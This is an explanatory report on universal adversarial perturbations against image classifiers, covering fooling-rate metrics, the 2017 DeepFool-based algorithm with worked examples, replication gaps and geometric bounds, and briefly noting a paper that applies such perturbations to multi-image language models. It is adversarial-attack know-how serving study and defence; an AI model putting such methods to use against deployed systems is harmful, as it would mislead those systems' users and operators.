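# Universal adversarial perturbations and their faster generation from the orientation of perturbation vectors

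## What is a universal adversarial perturbation, and how is its strength measured?

A universal adversarial perturbation is one small, fixed change that makes an image classifier give a different answer for most of the pictures to which someone adds it. For example, the same faint pattern of noise can change the label of both a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a teapot. Researchers had known since 2013 that noise computed separately for each picture could fool neural networks. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016; usually dated 2017, after its conference publication) found a universal pattern for each of the six networks they tried and gave the first algorithm for building one. That algorithm is slow, and Dai and Shu (2019) proposed a faster variant in *Fast-UAP* that uses the directions of the successive corrections to the pattern.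 They report their results as percentages, which are easy to misread.

### Pictures as points

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255, which makes 150,528 numbers in all. This list can be written as a vector x, which is a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Adding a perturbation v to x entry by entry gives a nearby point, x + v.

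A classifier takes such a point and outputs one score per label. Its prediction, k(x), is the label with the highest score. Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, so the networks output 1,000 scores. The points where the two highest scores tie form the decision boundary, a surface dividing the space into regions that each have one predicted label. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that moves a point across this boundary and so changes the prediction.

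Suppose a classifier labels two-pixel images as cat or dog, and the cat score exceeds the dog score by f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 300. A positive f means cat, and the boundary is the straight line where f = 0. Picture A, at (60, 40), has f = 40, so it is labeled cat. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the shortest path to a flat boundary like this one, which runs parallel to the weight vector w = (3, 4) and has length |f(x)| divided by the length of w. Here the distance is 40/5 = 8, and the step is (−4.8, −6.4). It reaches the line at (55.2, 33.6), and going any further in that direction changes the label to dog. This shortest step is A's minimal perturbation. A real network's boundary is curved, and no formula gives the distance. The paper's DeepFool algorithm approximates it by treating the boundary as flat around the current point, stepping to that flat boundary, and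 repeating until the label changes. It then lengthens the total step by 2% to make sure it crosses the real boundary. The result is not guaranteed to be the shortest possible step, but in practice it is very short.

Picture B, at (80, 30), has f = 60 and a minimal perturbation of length 12. Adding the single vector v = (−10, −10) lowers f by 70 for any picture, so A drops to −30 and B to −10, and both are now classified as dogs. The same v works on both, so it doesn't have to be computed for each picture. Picture C, at (30, 40), has f = −50 and was already classified as a dog, so v lowers its f further without changing its label. With two labels and a flat boundary, a fixed vector can change labels in only one direction.

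### The two conditions

Let μ stand for the distribution of natural images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call v universal for a classifier k when it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ τ, for a random image x from μ

The first condition caps the size of v at ξ. The second requires v to change the label with at least a target probability τ. This report uses τ because the literature uses δ inconsistently. In the 2017 paper, the target is 1 − δ, where δ is the share of images allowed to keep their label. Dai and Shu use δ for the target itself, and several later papers use it for the perturbation.

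Any v under the cap that changes enough labels is a universal perturbation, even if a smaller one exists, so one network has many. A label counts as changed when the classifier's output for x + v differs from its output for x, whether or not either output is correct. The results therefore measure how often v changes the output, which is different from how much it reduces accuracy.

### Size and direction

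The subscript p in the first condition specifies the norm, the rule for measuring a vector's size. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The maximum norm (p = ∞) is the largest absolute value of any entry. A vector can be smaller than another in one norm and larger in the other. Picture A's minimal perturbation has Euclidean norm 8 and maximum norm 6.4. The step (−5.72, −5.72) also makes the classifier label A a dog, and it has a larger Euclidean norm, 8.09, but a smaller maximum norm, 5.72.

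The 2017 paper set the usual caps on a perturbation's size, which are 10 in the maximum norm, on the 0–255 pixel scale, or 2,000 in the Euclidean norm. The average ImageNet validation image has a maximum norm of about 250 and a Euclidean norm of about 50,000, so each cap is about 4% of the image's norm. The maximum-norm cap, written as 10/255 in papers that rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, is still the standard. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for every method it compares.

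Both caps are set at 4%, but they limit perturbations differently. A perturbation with every entry at plus or minus 10 has a Euclidean norm of about 3,880, nearly twice the Euclidean cap. The Euclidean cap doesn't limit individual pixels, so the whole perturbation can be concentrated in a few places. Dai and Shu dropped it for that reason, after seeing colour shifts near the edges of their images. They instead clip every entry to between −10 and 10.

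A universal perturbation at the cap of 4% of the image's Euclidean norm is hard to see, but it is much larger than the perturbation needed to fool a network on a single image. DeepFool's per-image perturbations averaged 0.27% of the image's norm for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, so a universal perturbation at the cap is about fifteen to twenty times as large. The gap is smaller in the maximum norm. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) gives a size of 10 for universal perturbations, compared with about 2 for per-image perturbations that already do considerable damage.

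Sheer length does not explain the effect, however. Random vectors of Euclidean norm 2,000 changed the label of only 10% of validation images in the 2017 experiments on CaffeNet, while a universal perturbation of the same norm changed 85%. What separates them is orientation, the direction of a vector regardless of its length, and the standard way to compare two orientations is the cosine of the angle between them:

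cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖₂ ‖b‖₂)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In the toy example, A's minimal perturbation and the universal v have a cosine of 0.99.

In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. With 150,528 entries, the cosine between them is typically around 0.003. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet by shuffling the training images differently each time, and no pair had a cosine above 0.1. They reasonably take this as a sign of diversity, since a cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees. But 0.1 is also well over thirty times the chance level, so the perturbations could still share a component, and the researchers note that all five show a similar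 pattern.

### What the fooling rate counts

The second condition speaks of a probability over all natural images, which nobody can compute. The fooling rate, or fooling ratio, is the estimate: take n images, add v to each, and report the share whose predicted label changes. Both the 2017 paper and Dai and Shu report it on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, none of which went into building v. With that many images, the luck of the draw shifts the figure by a few tenths of a percentage point at most. (Luck in building v is a separate matter.)

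The fooling rate is different from the loss of accuracy because it doesn't depend on the true labels. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, the classifier initially labels 700 correctly.

| Before adding v | After adding v | Images | Fooled? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 210 | no | unchanged |
| right | wrong | 490 | yes | falls |
| wrong | right | 30 | yes | rises |
| wrong | same wrong label | 60 | no | unchanged |
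| wrong | another wrong label | 210 | yes | unchanged |

The fooling rate is (490 + 30 + 210) / 1,000, or 73%, while accuracy falls 46 points, from 70% to 24%. The 27-point gap comes from the images that were already misclassified. Those that change to another wrong label raise the fooling rate without affecting accuracy, and those that become correct raise both.

Shafahi and colleagues object that the measure counts images whose label changes from wrong to right, so they report accuracy instead. The objection is logically sound, but such images should be rare on ImageNet, because universal perturbations tend to push images towards a few labels, and only images that belong under those labels can be corrected by accident. Changes from one wrong label to another probably inflate the figure far more. CaffeNet misclassifies 42.6% of its test images before perturbation, so many images could change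 in this way.

They also called the fooling ratio an uncommon metric by then, but it is still common in work on universal perturbations. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) describes it as widely used and ranks methods by it. However, papers do not all define it the same way. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image recognition, defines the fooling rate as the share of correctly classified inputs that become misclassified, which gives 490/700, or 70%, in the invented case. Comparing fooling rates across papers is safe only after checking the formula each one uses.

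Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, also object that the fooling rate ignores what the new label is. About 12% of ImageNet's categories are dogs, and mistaking one breed for another counts the same as mistaking a stop sign for something else. One of their remedies is to count an image as fooled only if its original label falls out of the classifier's top K predictions. On 10,000 correctly classified images, DeepFool's perturbations nearly always just swapped the top two predictions, and never moved the original label below third place. The area under the curve of this stricter rate against K was 0.02 for DeepFool and between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on the network, for universal perturbations from the 2017 algorithm. Part of that gap exists because DeepFool's perturbations are smaller, since it stops as soon as it has crossed the nearest boundary.

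### What the attacker wants and knows

The measures so far apply to untargeted attacks, in which any new label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and wants the classifier to assign it to most images. Success is measured by the share of perturbed images labelled t, but papers again use different formulas. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) counts all images, whereas *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) leaves out those that already belong to class t. The difference hardly matters with 1,000 equally common labels. With ten such labels and an accurate classifier, however, a perturbation that has no effect scores about 10% by the first formula and close to zero by the second. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial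 Perturbations* (2025) also leaves out the target class, and it reports the accuracy that remains under attack alongside the success rate, which captures what the fooling rate misses.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries. Work on universal perturbations uses the terms more narrowly. A white-box result is the fooling rate of v on the network used to compute it, and a black-box result is the fooling rate of the same v on another network. Dai and Shu, for example, compute a perturbation on DenseNet-121 and then test it on GoogLeNet. Their attacker has more information than NIST's black-box definition allows, because the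 pictures come from the ImageNet training set, and NIST lists access to data distributed like the training data among its intermediate, grey-box assumptions. It is harder to say how well perturbations carry over when the two networks have less in common.

An attacker with a universal perturbation doesn't have to compute a new one for each input. DeepFool took about 0.8 seconds per image for GoogLeNet on a modest graphics card of its day, or about eleven hours for the 50,000 validation images. Adding a precomputed v takes one addition per pixel value. The attacker also doesn't need access to the network when the image arrives. Shafahi and colleagues mention attackers who cannot compute a perturbation on the go, and others who want to disguise an object they will only choose later, in the field. Universal perturbations are also useful beyond classifiers, for the same reasons. *LAMP* (2026)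 builds them against language models that take several images at once, for an attacker who controls neither the number of tampered images the model receives nor their order.

In exchange, the attacker accepts a larger perturbation that fails on some pictures. Someone also has to compute v beforehand, which with the 2017 algorithm can mean running DeepFool on thousands of pictures several times over.

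## How did the first algorithm build one perturbation from many images?

The 2017 algorithm goes through a set of pictures one at a time. When the current v fails to change a picture's label, the algorithm adds a small step to v so that the label does change. DeepFool computes those steps and takes up most of the running time.

### DeepFool with more than two labels

A classifier with two labels has one boundary to cross. An ImageNet network has 1,000 labels, so a picture's label may share a boundary with each of the other 999. DeepFool moves the picture toward the boundary it estimates to be nearest.

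Let gₖ(x) be the score of the picture's original label minus the score of rival k. This gap is positive while the original label leads and zero where the two scores tie. If the scores were exactly linear, the distance to the boundary with k would be

gₖ(x) / ‖∇gₖ(x)‖₂

where ∇gₖ(x), the gradient, lists how fast the gap grows with each pixel value. DeepFool works this out for every rival, picks the rival j with the smallest result, and takes the step

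r = −( gⱼ(x) / ‖∇gⱼ(x)‖₂² ) ∇gⱼ(x)

It then does the same from the new point until the label changes, and lengthens the total by 2% as before.

The earlier cat-and-dog classifier shows why the division matters. Picture A sits at (60, 40), where cat leads dog by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 300 = 40. If we add a third label, bird, which trails cat by 12x₁ − 5x₂ − 455, its gap at A is 65, so dog is still the runner-up. But the bird gap closes faster, because its gradient (12, −5) has length 13, while the dog gradient has length 5. The distances are 40/5 = 8 to dog and 65/13 = 5 to bird, so DeepFool steps towards bird, by (−4.62, 1.92), and reaches the tie at (55.38, 41.92). Adding bird shortens A's minimal perturbation from 8 to 5 and turns it by about 76 degrees.

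All the boundaries in that example are flat, so one step is enough. Another example, with pixel values on a smaller scale, has a picture at (4, 2) and a curved boundary given by the cat–dog gap g(x) = x₁x₂ − 4.

1. At (4, 2) the gap is 4 and the gradient is (2, 4). The flat estimate puts the boundary 0.89 away, and the step is (−0.4, −0.8).
2. At (3.6, 1.2) the gap is still 0.32, so the label is still cat. The new gradient is (1.2, 3.6), and the step is (−0.027, −0.08).
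3. At (3.573, 1.12) the gap is 0.002, which is practically on the boundary. Lengthening the whole perturbation by 2% takes the picture across, and the label becomes dog.

The two steps together have a length of 0.978. The nearest point on the boundary is (3.733, 1.071), at a distance of 0.966. DeepFool missed it because the first step followed the slope at (4, 2), and the second was too short to correct the direction.

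In the DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify the two-label version as a form of Newton's method, a standard way to find where a function equals zero. In their experiments it usually changed the label in fewer than three rounds, and they believed the perturbations it found were close to the smallest possible.

In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) later tested DeepFool's perturbations for two properties of a true minimal perturbation, which ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. DeepFool's perturbations had neither property. On a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten labels, the researchers could typically shrink them by close to a tenth before the fooling rate dropped sharply. The cosine between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary, which should be 1, averaged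 0.14 on that network, although it was 0.89 on the much simpler LeNet. Their method adds a correction that turns the perturbation towards the perpendicular. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it reduced the median length from 0.31 to 0.09 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1), using 37 gradient computations per picture instead of 23.

So the "minimal" perturbations in the 2017 algorithm may be about three times longer than necessary, at least on networks like that one. This does little harm because the algorithm only needs a reasonably short step that changes the label. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper for a software library of attacks and defences, describes the same procedure but allows any untargeted per-image attack in place of DeepFool.

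### From one picture to many

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a set X of pictures, a cap ξ and a target fooling rate τ. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set v = 0.
2. Take the next picture x. If the classifier already gives x + v a different label from x, go on to the next picture.
3. Otherwise run DeepFool from x + v to get an extra step Δv, so that x + v + Δv has a different label from x.
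4. Replace v with v + Δv, projected back under the cap.
5. After the last picture, measure the fooling rate on X. If it is below τ, go through the pictures again.

Projecting a vector under the cap means replacing it with the nearest vector that the cap allows, which depends on the norm. Under the Euclidean norm, projection shrinks the whole vector and keeps its direction. Under the maximum norm, it reduces only the entries that are too large, which can change the vector's direction. With a cap of 10, for example, the vector (12, 6) becomes (8.9, 4.5) under the Euclidean norm and (10, 6) under the maximum norm.

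In step 3, DeepFool starts from x + v, so each new step accounts for what v already does to that picture. A simpler method would compute one perturbation for each original picture, add them up and scale the sum to the cap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on CaffeNet, and it fooled far fewer images than their algorithm's v at the same length.

The perturbation v probably reaches the Euclidean cap of 2,000 well within a first pass through 10,000 pictures. DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet are typically about 95 long, or 0.19% of the image's norm. About 20 such steps in one direction would reach the cap. If every step were perpendicular to all the others, it would take about 440, because the squares of perpendicular lengths add up. The steps from x + v will differ somewhat in length, but v should still reach the cap during the first pass unless they largely cancel out. After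 that, the algorithm mostly changes v's direction, and each new step displaces part of the earlier ones.

### Three pictures by hand

Suppose each of three two-pixel pictures has one flat boundary. The table gives the direction straight to each boundary, as a vector of length 1, and the distance to it.

| Picture | Direction to the boundary | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 5 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
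| 3 | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 |

Only the part of v along a picture's direction brings that picture closer to its boundary. This part, v's reach, is the dot product of v with the direction. If the reach is less than the distance to the boundary, the smallest extra step needed is the difference times the direction. To keep the numbers simple, this example leaves out the 2% lengthening, counts a picture on the boundary as fooled, and uses a maximum-norm cap of 6, which v never exceeds.

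| Pass | Picture | Reach of v | Needed | Step added | New v | Length of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 1 | (−2.4, 3.2) | (2.6, 3.2) | 4.12 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | (3.4, 3.8) | 5.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.4 | 5 | (1.6, 0) | (5, 3.8) | 6.28 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 1 | (−0.58, 0.77) | (4.42, 4.57) | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.28 | 5 | none | (4.42, 4.57) | 6.36 |

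Picture 2 was only 1 away from its boundary at the start. The step for picture 1 then pushed it 3 further back, so the algorithm had to add a step of length 4, and that step made v shorter. The length of a sum depends on the cosine between its two parts:

‖v + Δv‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖Δv‖² + 2 ‖v‖ ‖Δv‖ cos(v, Δv)

If v has Euclidean length 5, the step has length 4 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6, the squared length of their sum is 25 + 16 − 24 = 17, so v shrinks to about 4.12. A step shortens v whenever the cosine is negative and the step is shorter than 2‖v‖ times the cosine's absolute value, which is 6 here. Dai and Shu attribute the 2017 algorithm's slowness to such losses of length.

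The same step also reduced picture 1's reach from 5 to 2.6, so v no longer fooled it. The algorithm does not keep a picture fooled after the loop moves past it, so it needs repeated passes. After the first pass, v fools pictures 2 and 3. If the target is two pictures out of three, the algorithm stops there.

If the target is to fool all three pictures, the algorithm never stops. Each step for picture 1 reduces v's reach for picture 2, and vice versa. These losses shrink from pass to pass, and v approaches (5, 5) without reaching it. Restoring the 2% doesn't help, because each loss is larger than the margin it adds. Yet the vector (5.1, 5.2) fools all three pictures and fits under the cap. The algorithm doesn't find it because every step goes only just far enough for one picture.

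A tighter cap causes a different failure. With a maximum-norm cap of 4.5, the first step would give (5, 0) and the projection would cut it to (4.5, 0), which doesn't reach picture 1's boundary. No vector under that cap fools picture 1, so the algorithm would keep adding steps for it and cutting them back.

### The ImageNet results

For the main experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each perturbation v from 10,000 ImageNet training images, an average of ten per label, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. They attacked six networks in the white-box setting, from the eight-layer CaffeNet to the 152-layer ResNet-152.

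| Network | Euclidean cap: images in X | Euclidean cap: new images | Maximum-norm cap: images in X | Maximum-norm cap: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 85.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 84.0% |

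Under the maximum-norm cap, v had a fooling rate of 77.8% to 93.7% on the new images. It did almost as well on these as on the images used to build it, with a gap of at most 2.4 points anywhere in the table. When built from 10,000 images, v therefore works on ImageNet pictures in general.

VGG-16 has the highest fooling rate of the six networks under the Euclidean cap but the second lowest under the maximum-norm cap, so neither column alone is enough to rank the networks by robustness.

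Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also varied the size of X for GoogLeNet. A perturbation built from only 500 images fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation set. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so at least half of them had no picture in X. The perturbation worked without an example of every label, which fits the idea that boundaries around different pictures face in related directions. But v reached 78.9% with 10,000 images, so the algorithm does need thousands of pictures to do well.

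Others have had trouble matching these rates. In *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Kühne and Tödtli (2020) reran the experiment on five of the networks under the maximum-norm cap, with 10,000 training images and 20 passes.

| Network | 2017 result | Kühne and Tödtli |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94% | 90% |
| GoogLeNet | 79% | 82% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 59% |
| VGG-19 | 78% | 54% |
| ResNet-152 | 84% | 73% |

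They found that several settings were not documented well enough, including the networks' trained weights, so they used public weights instead. Their perturbations looked much like the originals, with the same fine line-shaped structures, and they took this as a sign that configuration details caused the differences. The projection may be one of those details. They describe the algorithm as scaling the whole vector down when it grows too large, whereas the 2017 algorithm, under the maximum norm, clips only the entries over the limit. Scaling leaves a weaker perturbation, because a few large entries cause all the others to shrink. If their code follows the description, this could account for part of the shortfall.

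Shafahi and colleagues also reran the original code, using 5,000 images and ten passes. With v added, GoogLeNet still classified 40.7% of the validation images correctly, and VGG-16 36.0%. Apart from the few that v corrected by accident, these images kept their original labels, so the fooling rates can't have been much above 59% and 64%. The 2017 paper reported 78.9% and 78.3%. Using half as many images may explain some of the difference. Two independent reruns have now produced fooling rates well below the published figure for VGG-16, while the evidence for GoogLeNet is mixed.

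A 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues lists a later method with fooling rates of 97.4% on VGG-16 and 96.4% on VGG-19. The rates of about 78% in 2017 therefore reflected the first algorithm's limits, and the networks were more vulnerable than those rates suggested.

### Where the time goes

Each pass runs DeepFool once for every picture that v doesn't yet fool, so at most 10,000 times in the main experiment. DeepFool takes 0.8 seconds per image for GoogLeNet, so a pass that runs it on every picture would take about 2 hours and 13 minutes. Later passes are faster because they skip more pictures. Once v fools three quarters of the set, a pass needs 2,500 runs, or about 33 minutes. Checking whether v fools a picture is quick because it needs only a prediction and no gradients.

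Much of DeepFool's running time comes from the number of labels. To find the nearest of 999 boundaries, it has to compute a gradient for each of them in every round. The usual shortcut is to check only some of the labels. Kühne and Tödtli found the running time highly sensitive to how many DeepFool checked, and checking all of them was infeasible on their equipment. In their tests, checking more labels generally gave a better v, though with exceptions, so the algorithm's strength depends partly on how much computing time its user allows.

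The algorithm also has to process the images one at a time. DeepFool starts from x + v, and v may have changed at the previous image, so the algorithm can't compute the steps for a hundred images in parallel, which is the kind of work graphics cards are built for. Zhang and colleagues note that the number of iterations therefore grows in proportion to the number of images, and that DeepFool is itself one of the slower attacks. In the rerun by Shafahi and colleagues, ten passes over 5,000 images took 9,856 seconds for GoogLeNet and 6,076 for VGG-16. For GoogLeNet, that averages about 0.2 seconds per visit to an image, including visits that needed no step.

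Nobody can predict how many passes the algorithm will need to reach a given target, and Shafahi and colleagues point out that its outer loop isn't guaranteed to converge. When Dai and Shu ran the 2017 algorithm on seven networks, it never reached 80% on VGG-16, VGG-19 or ResNeXt-101, so with 80% as its stopping target it would have run indefinitely on those three.

Its users have therefore added their own stopping rules. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox sets a maximum number of iterations, and Dai and Shu stopped when the fooling rate no longer rose. Kühne and Tödtli reported their results after the twentieth pass, by which time the average rate over the last five passes typically varied by less than half a percentage point. These choices affect any comparison of speed, because the algorithm's running time depends on both the target and the stopping rule.

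## Why can one perturbation cross the decision boundaries of most images?

The 2017 algorithm adds up thousands of steps, each computed for one image, and the sum also works on images not used to compute it. This would be very unlikely if the steps had nothing in common. The usual explanation is geometric. A minimal perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so its direction is the boundary's normal at that point. If the normals near different images point in related directions, one vector can move many images closer to their boundaries. A later version adds that the boundaries curve around many images in the same directions, so one short vector can reach them.

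### How long would random noise have to be?

Suppose an image's decision boundary is flat and lies at distance ‖r‖ from the image. A random vector in d dimensions typically has only 1/√d of its length along the boundary's normal, so to cross the boundary it has to be about √d times as long as the minimal perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extended this kind of result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries don't curve too much.

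According to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to fool most ImageNet images, ten times the Euclidean cap of 2,000. For ImageNet, √d is about 390, so a random vector at the cap moves an image only about 5 units towards any given boundary and should mainly fool images that were already very close to one. The algorithm's v fools most images at the cap, so either the normals near different images are related or the boundaries are far from flat. With unrelated normals and nearly flat boundaries, even the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise.

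### Do the normals line up?

To find out, the researchers computed the minimal perturbation r(x) for n validation images, scaled each one to length 1, and made them the columns of a matrix:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖₂ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖₂ ]

The singular values of N measure how concentrated its columns are in a few directions. The first singular vector is the direction with the largest sum of squared cosines to the columns, and the first singular value is the square root of that sum. The second singular vector has the largest such sum among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The squared singular values add to n. If all the normals were identical, the first value would be √n and the rest zero, and if they were all perpendicular, every value would be 1.

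The three two-pixel pictures in the earlier worked example have the normals (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their squared cosines with (1, 0) are 1, 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 2. With (0, 1) they are 0, 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 1. The singular values are the square roots of these sums, √2 (about 1.41) and 1. Squaring removes the sign, so picture 2 adds 0.36 to the sum for (1, 0) even though a step in that direction moves it away from its boundary. Singular values can therefore show that normals lie close to the same line, but not whether they point the same way along it.

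On CaffeNet the singular values of N fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. Most of the normals therefore lie close to a subspace (the set of all combinations of a few chosen vectors) with far fewer dimensions than the image space. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and tested it on images not used to build N.

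| Perturbation of length 2,000 on CaffeNet | Images fooled |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 10% |
| Random vector in the span of the first 100 singular vectors | 38% |
| Vector from the 2017 algorithm | 85% |

A rough calculation suggests why the middle figure, 38%, isn't higher. In 100 dimensions, a random vector of length 2,000 typically has a component of about 200 along any given direction. The estimate of 20,000 for random noise implies that a typical boundary is about 50 away. If every normal lay within the subspace, v's component along the normal would usually be large enough, but it would point away from the boundary for half of the images. The flat model therefore predicts a fooling rate of about 40%. The close match is partly luck, because the normals don't lie wholly in the subspace and a real network has other boundaries nearby. Unlike a random draw, the algorithm can favour one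 side over the other, because each of its steps goes towards a boundary.

### A bound for flat boundaries

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem. For simplicity, they assume that every image is at distance 1 from its boundary, so all lengths below are in boundary distances. The theorem uses four quantities:

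- m is the number of dimensions of a subspace S.
- ξ is a projection error. The part of each normal that lies in S has length at least 1 − ξ. (This ξ has nothing to do with the norm cap.)
- δ is the share of images that may keep their label.
- e is the constant 2.718.

If the boundary near almost every image is flat out to a distance ρ, where

ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ))

then there is a vector v, no longer than ρ, such that at least a share 1 − δ of the images change label under either v or −v.

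The theorem guarantees a universal direction, but its weakness is that the sign can differ between images. A flat boundary lies on only one side of an image, as in the cat-and-dog classifier, so only one of v and −v can cross it. If every image must get the same sign, the better of v and −v is guaranteed to fool only half as many images as when the sign is chosen for each image.

In the proof, v is a random vector of length ρ in S. The part of an image's normal outside S is perpendicular to v, so it has no effect. The part inside has length at least 1 − ξ, so v or −v crosses the boundary whenever the cosine between v and that part is at least δ/√(em) in absolute value. In m dimensions a random cosine is typically around 1/√m, and by a standard lemma its absolute value is below δ/√(em) with probability at most δ. Each image therefore changes label with probability at least 1 − δ for a random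 v. Averaged over all v, the share of images fooled is at least 1 − δ, so at least one v fools that share or more.

With m = 100, δ = 0.1 and no projection error, ρ is about 165 boundary distances. The same formula with all 150,528 dimensions gives about 6,400, so a shared subspace of 100 dimensions shortens the vector by a factor of 39. But 165 is still far too long, since real universal perturbations at the cap of 2,000 are only about fifteen to twenty times as long as the average per-image perturbation.

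Some of the excess comes from the lemma, since treating the cosine as normally distributed gives about 80 instead of 165. For a linear classifier with L labels, the dimension m is at most L − 1, because every normal is a difference between two of its L weight vectors. But the researchers report that m is typically larger than L for deep networks, which would put the bound above 520 for ImageNet.

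They conclude that the flat model only partly explains the vulnerability. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem gives a length that is sufficient for a vector drawn at random from S, and a carefully chosen vector could work at a much shorter length even if every boundary were flat.

### A bound for curved boundaries

A picture's normal r(x) and a direction v at right angles to it lie in a plane, and the boundary cuts this plane in a curve. If the curve is a straight line, a step along v runs parallel to it and never reaches it. If the curve bends round the picture, like a circular wall around someone standing inside it, a long enough step along v reaches it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this positive curvature. If the curve bends away from the picture, the curvature is negative and the step leads further from the boundary.

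Their second theorem needs a way to measure the bending. Let F be the score of the rival label minus the score of the original one, and let H be its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient ∇F changes from point to point. Both are taken at the boundary point x + r(x). The theorem assumes that a quadratic formula describes the boundary well out to a distance ρ. It also assumes a subspace S of m dimensions in which, for almost every image, all but a share β of the directions v satisfy

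uᵀHu / ‖∇F‖₂ ≥ κ‖u‖₂²

for every vector u in the plane of r(x) and v. In geometric terms, the boundary in that plane stays inside a circle of radius 1/κ. A larger κ means a tighter bend. Nothing is assumed about where the normals point. The theorem then guarantees a single vector v, no longer than

ρ = (1/κ) √(2 log(2/δ) / m) + 1/√κ

that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images. The logarithm is the natural one. This time there is no choice between v and −v, because a boundary that bends round the picture lies on both sides of it.

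The proof again draws v at random from the vectors of length ρ in S. For a direction that meets the assumption, the quadratic formula puts F at x + v, divided by ‖∇F‖, at no less than

κρ² + (1 − 2κ)(r · v) + κ − 1

and a positive value means a new label. The term κρ² is the same for every direction. Only r · v can do harm, when v happens to point away from the nearest boundary point, and in a subspace with many dimensions r · v is rarely large. The proof picks ρ long enough for κρ² to outweigh it with probability at least 1 − δ, then averages over images as before. In the formula for ρ, 1/√κ is the length at which bending alone is enough, and the other term is the allowance for an unlucky r · v. Extra dimensions make this allowance smaller, whereas in the flat theorem they make the bound longer.

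| κ | Radius of the circle, 1/κ | Bound on v, with m = 100 and δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 34 |

The bound of 1.2 looks spectacular next to the flat theorem's 165, but κ = 1 is the extreme case. The nearest boundary point is at distance 1, and a curve that bent round the picture any more tightly would come closer than that. The lower rows are more informative. A bound of fifteen to twenty boundary distances, the length of real universal perturbations, needs a κ of only 0.02 to 0.03. Such a boundary would look almost flat close to the picture. (The quadratic formula in the paper lacks the usual factor of ½. If κ is read as ordinary curvature, putting the factor back raises these bounds, but by less than a factor of two.)

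*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review that shares an author with both 2017 papers, points out that the difficulty of an attack depends on the distance to the boundary, not on its shape. The theorem fixes the shortest distance at 1, and curvature then determines how far away the boundary is in other directions. The theorem therefore does not show that curved boundaries are easier to attack in general.

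### Finding the curved directions

The curved theorem also suggests that universal perturbations can be built by finding the subspace and drawing a random vector from it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on LeNet, a small early network, trained on CIFAR-10. They moved each of 100 training images to its boundary, took the Hessian there, removed the part along the normal, and averaged the results. The eigenvectors of this average with the largest eigenvalues span the subspace. They are the directions in which the boundaries bend most on average.

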